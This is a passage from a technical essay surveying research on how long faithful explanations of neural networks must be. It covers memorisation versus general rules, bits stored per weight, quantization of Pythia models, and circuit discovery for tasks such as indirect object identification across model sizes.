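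Raventós and colleagues claimed that, above the threshold, more training only brings a transformer closer to the general method. They trained the smaller transformer for 2 million steps, four times their usual number, and the threshold didn't move. Wurgaft and colleagues disagree. They trained a transformer to estimate the mix of balls in an urn from a series of draws, and saw it drift slowly towards memorising even with very many tasks. If they are right, greater breadth delays the return of the long explanation but may not prevent it. They add that the delay could become infinite if memorising and the general method give nearly the same outputs.

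They also found that wider networks penalise complexity less and memorise more. When a developer increases both breadth and network size, the added breadth therefore tends to shorten the explanation while the larger network tends to lengthen it.

### Enough compute to run the rule

More compute changed the result in the cellular automaton experiment by Finzi and colleagues. The automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at the same time. A cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours, which gives eight possible patterns, so eight bits specify the rule. They used rule 54, under which a cell flips if at least one of its neighbours is 1.

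A cell's state after ten steps depends on 21 starting cells, which have about 2.1 million possible patterns, so a table that maps each pattern directly to the answer takes about 2.1 million bits. Applying the rule ten times requires storing only the rule's eight bits and a short instruction to repeat, but it takes 100 cell updates in ten successive rounds.

A predictor that doesn't have enough compute to run all the rounds can still do better than guessing by learning regularities in how the cells behave. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton in which recognisable objects form, move and collide. An observer with limited compute can learn the kinds of object and what each one does. That catalogue is much longer than the rules of the game.

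With rule 54, epiplexity first rose as the models got more compute. It then dropped sharply once a model could run the rule step by step, because the eight-bit rule made the longer description unnecessary. The rule is slow to use, however, and a reader who can't carry out all the steps still needs something like the longer description.

Finzi and colleagues think such drops are uncommon in natural data, which seems plausible for text. Even if simple physical laws ultimately produced every sentence on the web, no model could predict the next word by simulating the physics.

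### Refinement without a switch

Some small networks with a short true rule show no clear switch. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained transformers on sequences from a process that moves at random among three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. The best possible predictor tracks the probability of each state. The three probabilities sum to one, so they mark a point in a triangle, and a simple formula updates the point after every letter. Earlier research had shown that transformers encode this point in their internal activity, where a linear readout can recover it.

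Farrugia-Roberts trained 16 transformers for 10 million steps, with 64 newly sampled sequences at each step. The readout's error kept falling, roughly as a power law, and the prediction loss fell with it. Each sequence was ten letters long, so only 59,049 were possible, and each run contained 640 million. The networks' internal representations were therefore still improving after they had seen each possible sequence more than 10,000 times on average.

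As training continues, the formula becomes a better explanation if small errors are acceptable. An exact account of the internal activity must also describe how it departs from the formula, and that part may never disappear. In a single run of 100 million steps, the readout's error stopped falling after about 50 million, rose a little and then seemed to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that a finite transformer can't represent the exact probabilities and settles on something close to them. His simple model of this process predicted the levelling-off but didn't match the measured curve in detail. He describes the results as preliminary and claims only that the refinement correlates with the better predictions.

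### Fewer interpretations of logic gates

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks so small that they could list almost every possible explanation. The networks compute logic gates such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. In one network, they found 85 circuits that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly. They found an average of 536 consistent ways to read the units in each circuit as simpler gates, or about 45,000 readings in all.

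They next trained networks with two layers of three units to compute one to six gates at once. The number of valid interpretations fell as the number of gates rose to four, then did not change significantly. They had expected something like this, since a network with more to do has less spare capacity and may use each unit more efficiently.

Breadth sometimes helps by leaving fewer explanations to choose between. But the study counted interpretations and didn't compare their lengths. If extra gates only rule out some of the candidates, the shortest remaining one is at least as long as the shortest one before. A description of the behaviour certainly gets longer, because naming one of the eight possible gates takes three bits and each added gate takes up to three more. Network size had a far larger effect on the count. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as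 the width of the two layers went from two units to five.

### When a rule can replace the list

The explanations that became shorter share three conditions: a short rule produces the right answers, the network can carry it out, and the training data cover enough cases to make the rule more efficient than a list. Modular addition does not meet the third condition when the network is trained on only 10% or 20% of the pairs. A model of rule 54 does not meet the second until it has enough compute.

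A short rule, the capacity to run it and enough examples don't guarantee that a network will switch from memorising to the rule. DeMoss and colleagues' networks had all three, but kept the memorised table when trained without weight decay. Raventós and colleagues' transformers adopted ridge regression even without weight decay, and the researchers suspect that something else in training favoured simplicity.

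Much of what a language model learns fails the first condition. A person's name doesn't determine their birthday, and each birthday takes about 8.5 bits to state, so explaining a network that has memorized a million birthdays takes about 8.5 million bits for those facts alone. If the network also learns to add, the explanation of its addition can shrink to one line, but the explanation of the birthdays still grows with each one it learns.

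## Whole language models measured in bits

A language model learns spelling, arithmetic, birthdays and much else, and nobody has a list of everything it has learned. Researchers can still try to measure how many bits its weights hold. The size of the weight file sets an upper limit, so the shortest faithful explanation of a model with 8 billion weights at 16 bits each can't be much longer than 16 gigabytes. But much of the file is detail that hardly affects the output, such as the last few digits of each weight. It is harder to find out how much of the file matters, and whether that amount rises with training.

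### How precisely the weights must be set

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many weight settings give the same behaviour, measures a model's complexity by the volume of weight settings that keep the loss near its minimum. If every weight lies between −1 and 1, and a fraction V of all possible settings keeps the loss within ε of its minimum, then locating that region takes log₂(1/V) bits.

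If a model has a single weight and its loss rises as the square of the weight's distance from the best value, a tolerance of 0.01 allows a distance of 0.1 on either side. That is a tenth of the full range, so stating the weight takes 3.3 bits. A tolerance of 0.0001 allows a hundredth of the range and takes 6.6 bits. The allowed fraction V shrinks in proportion to ε^(1/2), where ε is the tolerance. Adding a second weight that matters just as much raises the exponent to 1, while adding one that has no effect leaves it at 1/2. This exponent is the learning coefficient, λ. For a network with d weights it is at most d/2, and it is lower when some weights are redundant.

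Redundancy can also be partial. Suppose two weights affect the output only through their product, and the best product is zero. Either weight can then take almost any value as long as the other is close to zero, so the low-loss region is shaped like a cross. Its volume shrinks as ε^(1/2) multiplied by log(1/ε). The general law is

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where m, the multiplicity, is 2 for the cross and 1 for the simpler cases.

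Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, turn this law into a two-part code. A looser tolerance shortens the description of the model but adds up to ε to the cost of each of the n training examples, so the best tolerance is about 1/n. The description of the model then has length

λ log n − (m−1) log log n

plus a term that stays bounded as n grows. With no redundant weights this is (d/2) log n, the same logarithmic growth that Bialek and colleagues found for a rule with a fixed number of parameters. Doubling the data adds about λ bits.

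More data can also change which solution is best, and so change λ. The total code length for a solution with loss L is roughly nL + λ log n, so with enough data, a more complex solution with a lower loss gives a shorter total code, as with epiplexity. Urdshals and colleagues note that theory explains such switches for idealised Bayesian learning, but that the evidence for ordinary network training is only experimental.

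### Rounding the Pythia models

If a network's weights don't need to be precise, they can be rounded. Storing each weight as one of 16 evenly spaced values takes 4 bits instead of 16 bits. Engineers call this quantization and use it to make models cheaper to run.

Urdshals and colleagues applied it to Pythia, a family of language models all trained on the same text in the same order. They used models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion weights, which the developers had saved at many points in training. For each saved copy, they looked for the smallest number of rounding levels that kept the increase in loss under 0.5. They also estimated λ by moving the weights randomly near their trained values and multiplying the average rise in loss by a constant.

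Later copies generally needed more levels, and the estimated λ also rose through training, though less smoothly in the smallest models. Over a long stretch of each model's training, the number of levels rose nearly linearly with λ, with an R² of about 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. The fits leave out some copies, and the study excluded the last part of training because the original runs seemed unstable there. When the researchers simplified the weight matrices instead of rounding them, the size needed also mostly rose with λ, but levelled off late in training for the largest model.

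The straight-line fit is weaker evidence than its R² suggests. Two quantities that both rise steadily through training will correlate to some extent even if they are unrelated, and the plots against training step look much like the plots against λ. The theory also predicts that the number of levels grows exponentially with λ, because the number of bits per weight is about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) and each added bit doubles the number of levels. However, an exponential curve can look straight over a narrow range.

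The estimates of λ are also far too small to take literally. They are in the hundreds, for models with up to billions of weights. With a λ of 300 and a trillion examples, the leading term of the code length is about 12,000 bits, or 1.5 kilobytes, which is surely not enough for a language model. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that these values are unrealistic. The method is accurate for simple linear networks, but nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer, and the estimate depends on settings that the theory doesn't fully determine. With their multiplier of 30, an estimate of 100 means that the loss rose by an average of 3.3 as the weights moved around, far more than the 0.5 allowed in the rounding test. Urdshals and colleagues therefore compare estimates only within one model's training, where the same bias may affect every copy.

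Even a tolerance of 0.5 is loose. In the loss formula that Finzi and colleagues use for language, cutting the training data from a trillion tokens to about 6.5 billion raises the loss by 0.5. A rounded model that passes this test could therefore have lost most of what it learned in later training.

### More data or a lower learning rate

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, varied the amount of data directly. They trained language models with 30 to 220 million weights on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens and then rounded the weights. For models of the same size, rounding did more damage after more training data. For the same data, it did less damage to larger models. They fitted the increase in loss, δ, with

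δ = C · (D^a / N^b) · e^(−P/c)

where D is the number of tokens, N is the number of weights, P is the number of bits kept per weight, and a, b, c and C are positive constants. The fitted a and b are similar, so the damage depends mainly on the number of tokens per weight. Past a certain point, extra training made the rounded model worse, because the added damage outweighed what the model had learned.

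Solving for P shows how many bits each weight needs for a given amount of damage:

P = c · (ln(C/δ) + a ln D − b ln N)

Each tenfold increase in data adds the same number of bits to every weight. If this formula held generally, the compressed size of a given network would grow with the logarithm of its training data, much more slowly than under the power law for epiplexity. Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training packs more information into the weights, which would make small changes to them more harmful.

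Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, attribute most of the effect to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training, so a model's later copies have both seen more data and trained at a lower rate. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, was trained on about 11 trillion tokens, with a constant learning rate for most of the run. The damage from rounding rose quickly at first, stayed fairly flat for trillions of tokens, then jumped when the rate came down.

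They also trained a network with 160 million weights at a constant learning rate and lowered the rate at different points between about 10 and 100 billion tokens. The damage was similar in every case. When they repeated Kumar and colleagues' experiment with the original schedule, which lowers the rate gradually throughout training, they too found that damage increased with data. With a constant rate followed by a short decline, the damage grew more slowly in a 70-million-weight network and not at all in the 160-million-weight one.

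A higher peak learning rate could also make a model tolerate rounding better at a similar loss, and averaging several copies of a model's weights helped too. A lower learning rate seems to let the weights settle in a narrower valley of the loss, where rounding is more likely to push them out. The number of bits left after rounding therefore depends partly on how training ended.

The later study covers far more data and reproduces the earlier result, then removes most of it. Rounding is therefore now only weak evidence that more data by itself lengthens a model's description. The study also weakens the Pythia result, because Pythia's learning rate fell during training too. But lowering the rate improves the model's predictions, so part of the lost tolerance to rounding could still come from something the model learned.

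### How much a weight can store

Another way to measure a network's contents is to train it on data whose information content is known exactly. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small transformers on random strings, which have no pattern to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The researchers calculated how many bits a network had memorised by subtracting the bits still needed to encode the strings with the network's help from the total in the strings.

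As the number of strings grew, the total amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A network with 6.9 million weights memorised at most 25 million bits, or about 36,000 strings. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average memorised per weight only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so nearly all the extra bits went unused.

The usual figure for facts is lower. Allen-Zhu and Li trained language models on invented biographies and found that the models stored about 2 bits per weight after seeing each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit after 100 times. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) review this result in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* and also look for the narrowest one-layer transformer that can learn a set of random facts perfectly, with up to 40,000 passes through the data. The width needed grew only with the logarithm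 of the number of facts, which seems to imply a capacity far above 2 bits per weight.

The result is less surprising when all the weights are counted. The largest set had 49,920 facts of about 14 bits each, or about 700,000 bits in all. To store them alone, the transformer's layer of 4,617 weights would have needed about 150 bits per weight, more than a 16-bit number can hold. Most of the information must have been in the table that gives the network a row of numbers for each person, place or other entity. That table contained 99% of the weights. With the table included, the six largest sets had between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per weight, close to the earlier figure.

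The number of bits stored per weight depends on the set-up. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, networks trained on random answers stored only about 0.78 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight to relate a language model's size to the facts it can hold. In most of these studies, capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so a network of fixed size eventually cannot memorise more detail, however much data it is trained on.

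To see what happens at that point with real text, Morris and colleagues compared a model with a larger one trained on much more text. They counted as memorised only the amount by which the smaller model predicted a text better than the larger one did, and treated what both predicted equally well as general knowledge. Memorisation of individual passages rose while the data fitted within the smaller model's capacity, then fell as the data outgrew it. With enough data, the model completed passages from its training set about as often as passages it had never seen. One explanation is that a full model can lower its loss further only by storing what many passages have in common.

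### Gigabytes for one model

Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. The table converts the measurements above into sizes for a model like this and adds the epiplexity estimate for its training data.

| Measure | Bits per weight | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stored at 16 bits | 16 | 16 GB |
| Random strings (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 3.6 GB |
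| Invented biographies (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 | 2 GB |
| Random answers (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*) | 0.78 | 0.8 GB |
| Epiplexity of 15 trillion tokens (Finzi and colleagues' formula) | 78 | 78 GB |

If the model used its whole capacity of 3.6 gigabytes to store text word for word, it could hold less than 0.1% of its training data, because each token takes about 2.5 bits to store even with the help of a good model's predictions. A list of training examples therefore can't explain most of what such a model does.

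The epiplexity estimate of 78 gigabytes is almost five times the size of the file, so this model can't have learned that much. The loss formula has a separate term for network size, which stays the same throughout training and cancels out of the area under the curve. The estimate would therefore be the same for a network of any size, even one with 8 million weights. The area also counts slow learning. A network that needs a thousand examples to learn what another learns from ten uses more bits during training without learning more in total. Loss-curve estimates are typically several times higher than requential ones, but this one would have to be about 22 times too high for the amount learned to fit within 3.6 gigabytes.

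The structure that epiplexity measures keeps growing with the data, while capacity limits how much of it one network can hold. Developers tend to enlarge the network along with the data, which raises that limit too.

### Facts, rules and noise

The shortest faithful explanation of a model can be no longer than a compressed file that still predicts the model's outputs within the tolerance. The rounding tests don't quite establish such a limit because, like the compression tests of DeMoss and colleagues, they check only the loss. For a model trained on text, the capacity figures set no strict upper or lower limit. They estimate how much a network can store about its data, but a network with room for 3.6 gigabytes may have learned something with a much shorter description, as the networks that learned modular addition did. The length is fairly certain only for networks trained on random strings,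 because a network that reproduces 25 million random bits has no explanation much shorter than 25 million bits.

Rounding a weight from 0.1374 to 0.14 makes it shorter but doesn't explain what it is for. Even a readable two-gigabyte account would take about four years to read at the pace Suzuki and Wang assume, reading day and night.

A bit count also doesn't show what the bits encode. A million bits could encode 118,000 birthdays, which are tedious to list but easy to understand, a set of interacting rules that takes years to work out, or accidents of training that an explanation with a reasonable tolerance can leave out. Morris and colleagues' reference model separates some of these, but it groups widely known facts with rules. If both models give Paris as the capital of France, that fact counts as general knowledge, although an explanation has to list it separately.

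Researchers can detect rules more directly when they design the data themselves. Basareh and colleagues made some sets of facts symmetric, so that if A is B's sibling, B is also A's sibling, and half the facts follow from the other half. From 360 facts upwards, these sets needed narrower networks than random facts did, but only after a thorough search for good training settings. When the researchers tuned just the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples per training step), symmetric facts needed as large a network as random ones. A network may therefore store a long list of facts even when it could have learned a shorter description.

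Facts and rules may also compete for the same space. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained a model with 800 million weights on 100 billion tokens, a tenth of which came from a small sample of text repeated 100 times. The model performed about as well as one half its size. Repeating a sample far fewer or far more times did little harm. Repetition also harmed the ability to copy a passage from earlier in the prompt, which is closer to a rule than a fact because it works for any text. In similar experiments with 3% repeated text, the worst-affected models copied about as well as a normal model a third of their size, although their overall loss was only slightly worse.

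Hernandez and colleagues suspect that memorising the sample takes up much of the network's capacity. By the figures above, 100 million tokens at about 3 bits each would fill roughly a tenth of the network if each weight holds 3.6 bits, or nearly two fifths if each holds the 1 bit that Allen-Zhu and Li measured after 100 exposures. Lack of space could explain the damage at 1 bit per weight, but probably not at 3.6.

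Explaining a single ability may not require most of these bits. Urdshals and colleagues point out that a size limit based on the loss over all text could be much too high for one ability, because much of what a network memorises may have nothing to do with that ability.

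## Circuits for a single behaviour in larger models

If explanations of a single behaviour didn't get longer as models grew, researchers could at least explain large models one behaviour at a time. To explain a behaviour, they usually look for a circuit.

A common test case is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given the text "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary".

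### Finding and scoring a circuit

Researchers start by representing the model as a graph. The nodes are the attention heads in each layer and the layer's MLP block, which processes each token separately. Each node adds its output to a running total that later nodes take as input, so edges run from earlier nodes to later ones. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, has 144 heads, 12 MLP blocks and 32,491 edges.

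To test an edge, they run the model on two prompts. The clean prompt is the sentence above. In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the drink, so the right answer becomes "John". They save the model's internal activity on the corrupted prompt, then run the clean prompt again, replacing that edge's value with the saved one. They remove the edge if the output still favours "Mary" about as strongly, and keep it if the output favours "Mary" less.

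A program called ACDC tests edges one at a time in this way. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once, then keeps the edges with the largest effects. Wu and Barez (2026) report in *Query Circuits* that ACDC took about five hours to find a circuit for one IOI prompt in a larger version of GPT-2, while attribution patching took less than ten seconds.

To score the finished circuit, researchers give every edge outside it the corrupted value and measure how much of the model's preference survives:

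faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the full model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John" is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one. If this difference is 2.4 with the circuit alone, the circuit's faithfulness is (2.4 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 80%.

This is a looser test than recomputing the model's behaviour to within a stated error. Researchers usually average the score over many prompts, so a circuit that overshoots on half of them and undershoots on the rest can still score 100%.

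### The same steps with more components

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, using copies saved during training on 300 billion tokens. They studied IOI and three other simple tasks, such as matching a verb to its subject. For each copy, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

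The IOI circuit works in three steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
2. Other heads use this to direct attention away from "John".
3. A last group of heads copies the remaining name to the output, while another group lowers the score of the repeated name.

These steps stayed much the same throughout training, although the heads that carried them out changed. In the model with 160 million weights, one head started copying names after about 4 billion tokens and stopped abruptly at about 30 billion, but the model could still do the task. The larger models used the same main steps, with small differences in the types of head. A three-line description in words therefore needed little revision as the training data or the number of weights increased.

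The number of components in the circuits tended to rise with model size. The correlation was 0.72 for IOI and ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 over the four tasks. This is rather weak evidence, because with six models a correlation of 0.72 arises by chance about one time in ten. Within a single model, circuit size sometimes held steady during training and sometimes fluctuated, but it did not grow steadily. This tests fairly directly whether more data lengthens a circuit, since the number of weights stays fixed. But even small models can do these tasks, and Tigges and colleagues warn that the results may differ for harder ones.

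In 2023, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* by Lieberum and colleagues applied circuit analysis to a much larger model, the 70-billion-weight Chinchilla, as it answered multiple-choice questions. The standard methods still identified a small set of heads and MLP blocks that directly affect which answer letter Chinchilla gives. It was harder to explain what those heads respond to. They respond partly to an option's position in the list, but this only partly predicted their behaviour when the researchers replaced the labels A to D with random letters.

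### Falling shares and rising counts

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, counted edges instead of components. In their main copying task, the model reads five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and should continue with the target. They ran ACDC three times for each of five word sets on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

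They report circuit size as a share of the model's edges. The table converts these shares to counts and also gives the number of bits needed to specify the circuit's edges if they follow no pattern. The last column gives the divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's, measured on one circuit per model.

| Weights | Edges in the model | Share in the circuit | Edges in the circuit | Bits to list them | Divergence |
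|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 1,324 | 30.9% | 409 | 1,200 | 0.24 |
| 160 million | 11,467 | 12.3% | 1,410 | 6,200 | 0.28 |
| 410 million | 80,581 | 4.4% | 3,546 | 21,000 | 0.29 |
| 1 billion | 10,009 | 9.1% | 911 | 4,400 | 0.48 |
| 1.4 billion | 80,581 | 2.8% | 2,256 | 14,800 | 0.50 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the number of edges in the circuit grows by a factor of 5.5, but their share of all possible edges falls by a factor of 11. The share falls because the number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, much faster than the circuit does.

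The 1-billion-weight model doesn't fit the trend because it has only 16 layers of 8 heads, while the 410-million-weight model has 24 layers of 16 heads. Each of its heads is four times as wide, so a short list of edges may leave out more of the computation inside each component.

Edge counts also depend on the counting convention. GPT-2 Small and the 160-million-weight Pythia model have the same number of layers and heads, but GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges and the Pythia model has 11,467. Most of the difference is because the GPT-2 count includes three edges wherever a component feeds a head, one for each way the head uses its input, while the Pythia count includes one.

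The five circuits also have different error tolerances. ACDC removes an edge if doing so changes the output by less than a threshold, and Bayat Makou and colleagues chose a threshold for each model. Moving one step up or down their list of thresholds changes a circuit's size two- or threefold, enough to reverse the order of the two largest circuits.

Two pairs of models share a threshold. The model with 1.4 billion weights is about nine times the size of the one with 160 million, but its circuit is only 1.6 times as large. The model with 1 billion weights is about fourteen times the size of the one with 70 million, and its circuit is 2.2 times as large. Circuits for copying therefore seem to grow with model size, but much more slowly than the models. The divergence is higher in the larger model of each pair, so circuits would probably grow faster at a fixed divergence. All the Pythia models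 learned from the same text, so none of this growth comes from extra data.

### Rare words and a common core

Bayat Makou and colleagues sorted words by how often they occur in the training data, to see whether the circuit depends on the words being copied. In every model with more than 70 million weights, the circuits were larger for rare words than for common ones. In the 1.4-billion-weight model, the circuit for the rarest words had about 2,600 edges, and the circuit for the most common words had about 2,000. If every kind of word needed its own edges, the explanation of copying would grow with the variety of words it covers.

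Most of the edges that differed between sets of words turned out to be interchangeable. In the 1.4-billion-weight model, adding the edges found for only one set to those found for all five raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that set and by 73 points on the others. Only 1–2% of the edges found for a single set appeared in all three repeats. In every model above 70 million weights, the edges found for at least three of the five sets were enough to recover nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

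They conclude that the model has several ways of doing the same computation and that ACDC picks among them somewhat arbitrarily, much as Méloux and colleagues found many valid circuits in toy networks. As a check, they trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and the same tests correctly detected the difference.

Rare words may still need a slightly longer explanation. In the 1.4-billion-weight model, circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on common words, but circuits found with common words were 72% accurate on rarer ones. The common-word circuits, which are smaller, seem to omit some edges that rare words need, even if those edges do nothing new. The size difference may be specific to copying, because it did not appear consistently in the same experiment with subject–verb agreement.

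### Variants of one task

Copying may be an unusually uniform task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, changed the wording, difficulty or subject matter of four tasks without changing what the model had to do. In GPT-2 Small and two models with 7 and 8 billion weights, they found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants of the same task. The table shows the number of pairs in which each circuit worked about as well on the other variant as that variant's own circuit did.

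| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Finding which object is in a box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Every circuit transferred in sequence completion, which is essentially copying. Results on the other tasks were much less uniform. In the box task, the model reads a list of which object is in which box, then names the object in one of the boxes. In the 7-billion-weight model, a circuit found with questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

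If only one of two circuits transfers to the other's variant, it may contain everything required for that variant, so one account could cover both. If neither transfers, the account probably needs at least one extra part. Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by the edges that matter for each, then finding a circuit for every group. This worked well for the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, but for the other pairs it wasn't consistently better than grouping prompts at random.

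With more training, a model's circuits for the same task may vary more from prompt to prompt. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a separate circuit for each prompt and measured what share of it consisted of components that recur across prompts for the same task. In saved copies of OLMo-2-1B from throughout training, this share was highest within the first 32 billion tokens and declined afterwards. An explanation that lists only the recurring components would therefore cover less of what the model does on each prompt as training continues.

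Some behaviours also need larger circuits than others. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied whether models predict a living or a non-living cause. "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the" by something like a storm. At 85% faithfulness, the circuit contained 1.7% of the edges in one model with 4 billion weights, but between 7% and 13% in three others, including GPT-2 Small. They describe these circuits as larger and more spread out than those for tasks such as IOI.

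Removing the 20 most important edges destroyed the behaviour in all four models, but reproducing it took far more edges. The number of edges whose removal destroys a behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how many an explanation has to cover.

When Punzo and colleagues changed both the sentences and the possible answers, the full models were still 84–94% accurate, but the animacy circuits were only 5–52% accurate. They had searched for the circuits using only the sentence pairs that a model answered as intended, slightly under half of the total. A complete explanation would also have to cover the rest.

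### From 85% to 95% faithfulness

Circuit size can depend more on the faithfulness required than on the model. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) measured IOI circuits in two versions of GPT-2 Small. Both received the same extra training text, but one also had adversarial training. In this training, a program repeatedly alters the internal representation of the input to worsen the model's predictions, and the model learns to predict well despite the changes. Both versions were more than 99% accurate on IOI.

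| Faithfulness required | Edges after ordinary training | Edges after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Elimadi tested circuit sizes that roughly doubled at each step, so the true size could be as small as about half the figure shown. Even so, going from 85% to 95% makes the circuit in the ordinary model at least eight times as large. The copying circuits grew by a factor of only five and a half between the smallest and largest Pythia models.

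Specifying which 1,000 edges belong to the circuit takes about 6,400 bits. Specifying 16,000 edges takes about 32,500 bits, as many as recording yes or no for every edge in the model. A circuit that large contains about half the model's edges, so it hardly summarizes the model.

The circuits for the ordinary and adversarially trained versions are the same size at 85% faithfulness but differ eightfold at 95%, so whether one model looks simpler than another can depend on the tolerance chosen. The difference at 90% and 95% also appeared with other strengths of adversarial training and with a different source of training text. IOI was the only task on which all the models performed equally well, so it isn't clear how general the effect is. But the result shows that training can shorten a high-faithfulness circuit without making the model smaller or worse at the task.

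### Circuits for single prompts

A better search might find smaller circuits than these. Wu and Barez looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to one prompt, such as a multiple-choice question about astronomy. They scored each circuit by how closely its preference for the right answer matched the full model's. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and a score of 0 means an error at least as large as the difference between the clean and corrupted prompts.

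In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 1.6 million edges, ordinary attribution patching didn't reach a score of 0.4 even with a circuit of 300,000 edges. Wu and Barez reached 0.4 with 5,000 edges.

Their method scores edges in the same way, but another language model first rewrites the question in up to nine ways. Attribution patching produces a circuit for each version, and the researchers keep the one that scores best on the original question. They argue that estimates from one prompt are noisy and don't account for how edges work together, so a slightly different wording can by chance produce a much better circuit.

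They chose the winner by the same score they then report, which makes the result look somewhat better than it is. But luck is probably not the main reason for the improvement. In a 1-billion-weight Llama model, the best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 until it had more than 50,000 edges, while the new method reached about 0.6 with 5,000. For IOI, they compared seven circuits of 500 edges each: one found from a single prompt, five from rewordings of it, and one from the task as a whole. All seven shared 66 edges, which suggests they are variants of one mechanism.

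Circuits with 5,000 edges scored about 0.6 in the 1-billion-weight model and 0.4 in the 8-billion-weight one. The difference suggests that the larger model needs more edges for the same score, although the tests did not cover exactly the same questions. A score of 0.4 also leaves a large error, and a circuit for one prompt may not work on the next.

The search method made a large difference for copying too. In the 1.4-billion-weight Pythia model, circuits from ACDC were 88% accurate on average. Attribution patching, which is faster, gave circuits of the same size that were 2% accurate, and it needed five times as many edges to reach 60%. Developers may only be able to run the faster method on their largest models. Reported circuits could therefore grow with model size partly because the search gets worse.

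### From one behaviour to all of them

How fast an explanation of the whole model grows as behaviours are added depends on how much their circuits overlap. Suppose every circuit has 1,000 edges. In one hypothetical model, all the circuits share 500 edges, and each has another 500 of its own. In another, each circuit's edges are drawn at random from the same pool of 20,000. The table shows how many different edges an explanation would have to cover.

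| Behaviours | No overlap | Common core of 500 edges | Common pool of 20,000 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 5,500 | 8,000 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 50,500 | 19,900 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,500 | 20,000 |

A common core of edges halves the total number of different edges, but the total keeps growing as behaviours are added. With a common pool of 20,000 edges, the total levels off after about a hundred behaviours. Specifying which 1,000 of those edges each behaviour uses still adds about 5,700 bits per behaviour if the selection follows no pattern, so the explanation can keep getting longer after the number of different edges has levelled off.

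The measured overlap between circuits in real models depends heavily on what researchers count. Li and Subramani compared circuits for six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion weights. When they counted heads and MLP blocks, the overlap was such that two tasks' circuits of 100 components each would share about 72. In one model, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of these were MLP blocks. Accuracy on a task fell almost as much when they disabled another task's circuit as when they disabled its own.

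The tasks shared almost no individual neurons inside the MLP blocks, except for two sets of science questions from the same source. Disabling a task's own neurons lowered accuracy by about 29 percentage points more than disabling another task's. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can use the same block for quite different computations. A list of blocks is short partly because it leaves out what happens inside them.

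The full list of neurons could be long even for a single task, because neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of the task's prompts typically made up only about 4% of any one prompt's circuit.

Differences between circuits can also overstate how much the behaviours differ. Two ACDC circuits for the same copying task in the 1.4-billion-weight Pythia model typically share about 56% of their edges, so combining them makes the list of edges about 44% longer without explaining anything new. Li and Subramani found that the components two attribution methods identified for one task overlapped less than the components one method identified for two different tasks.

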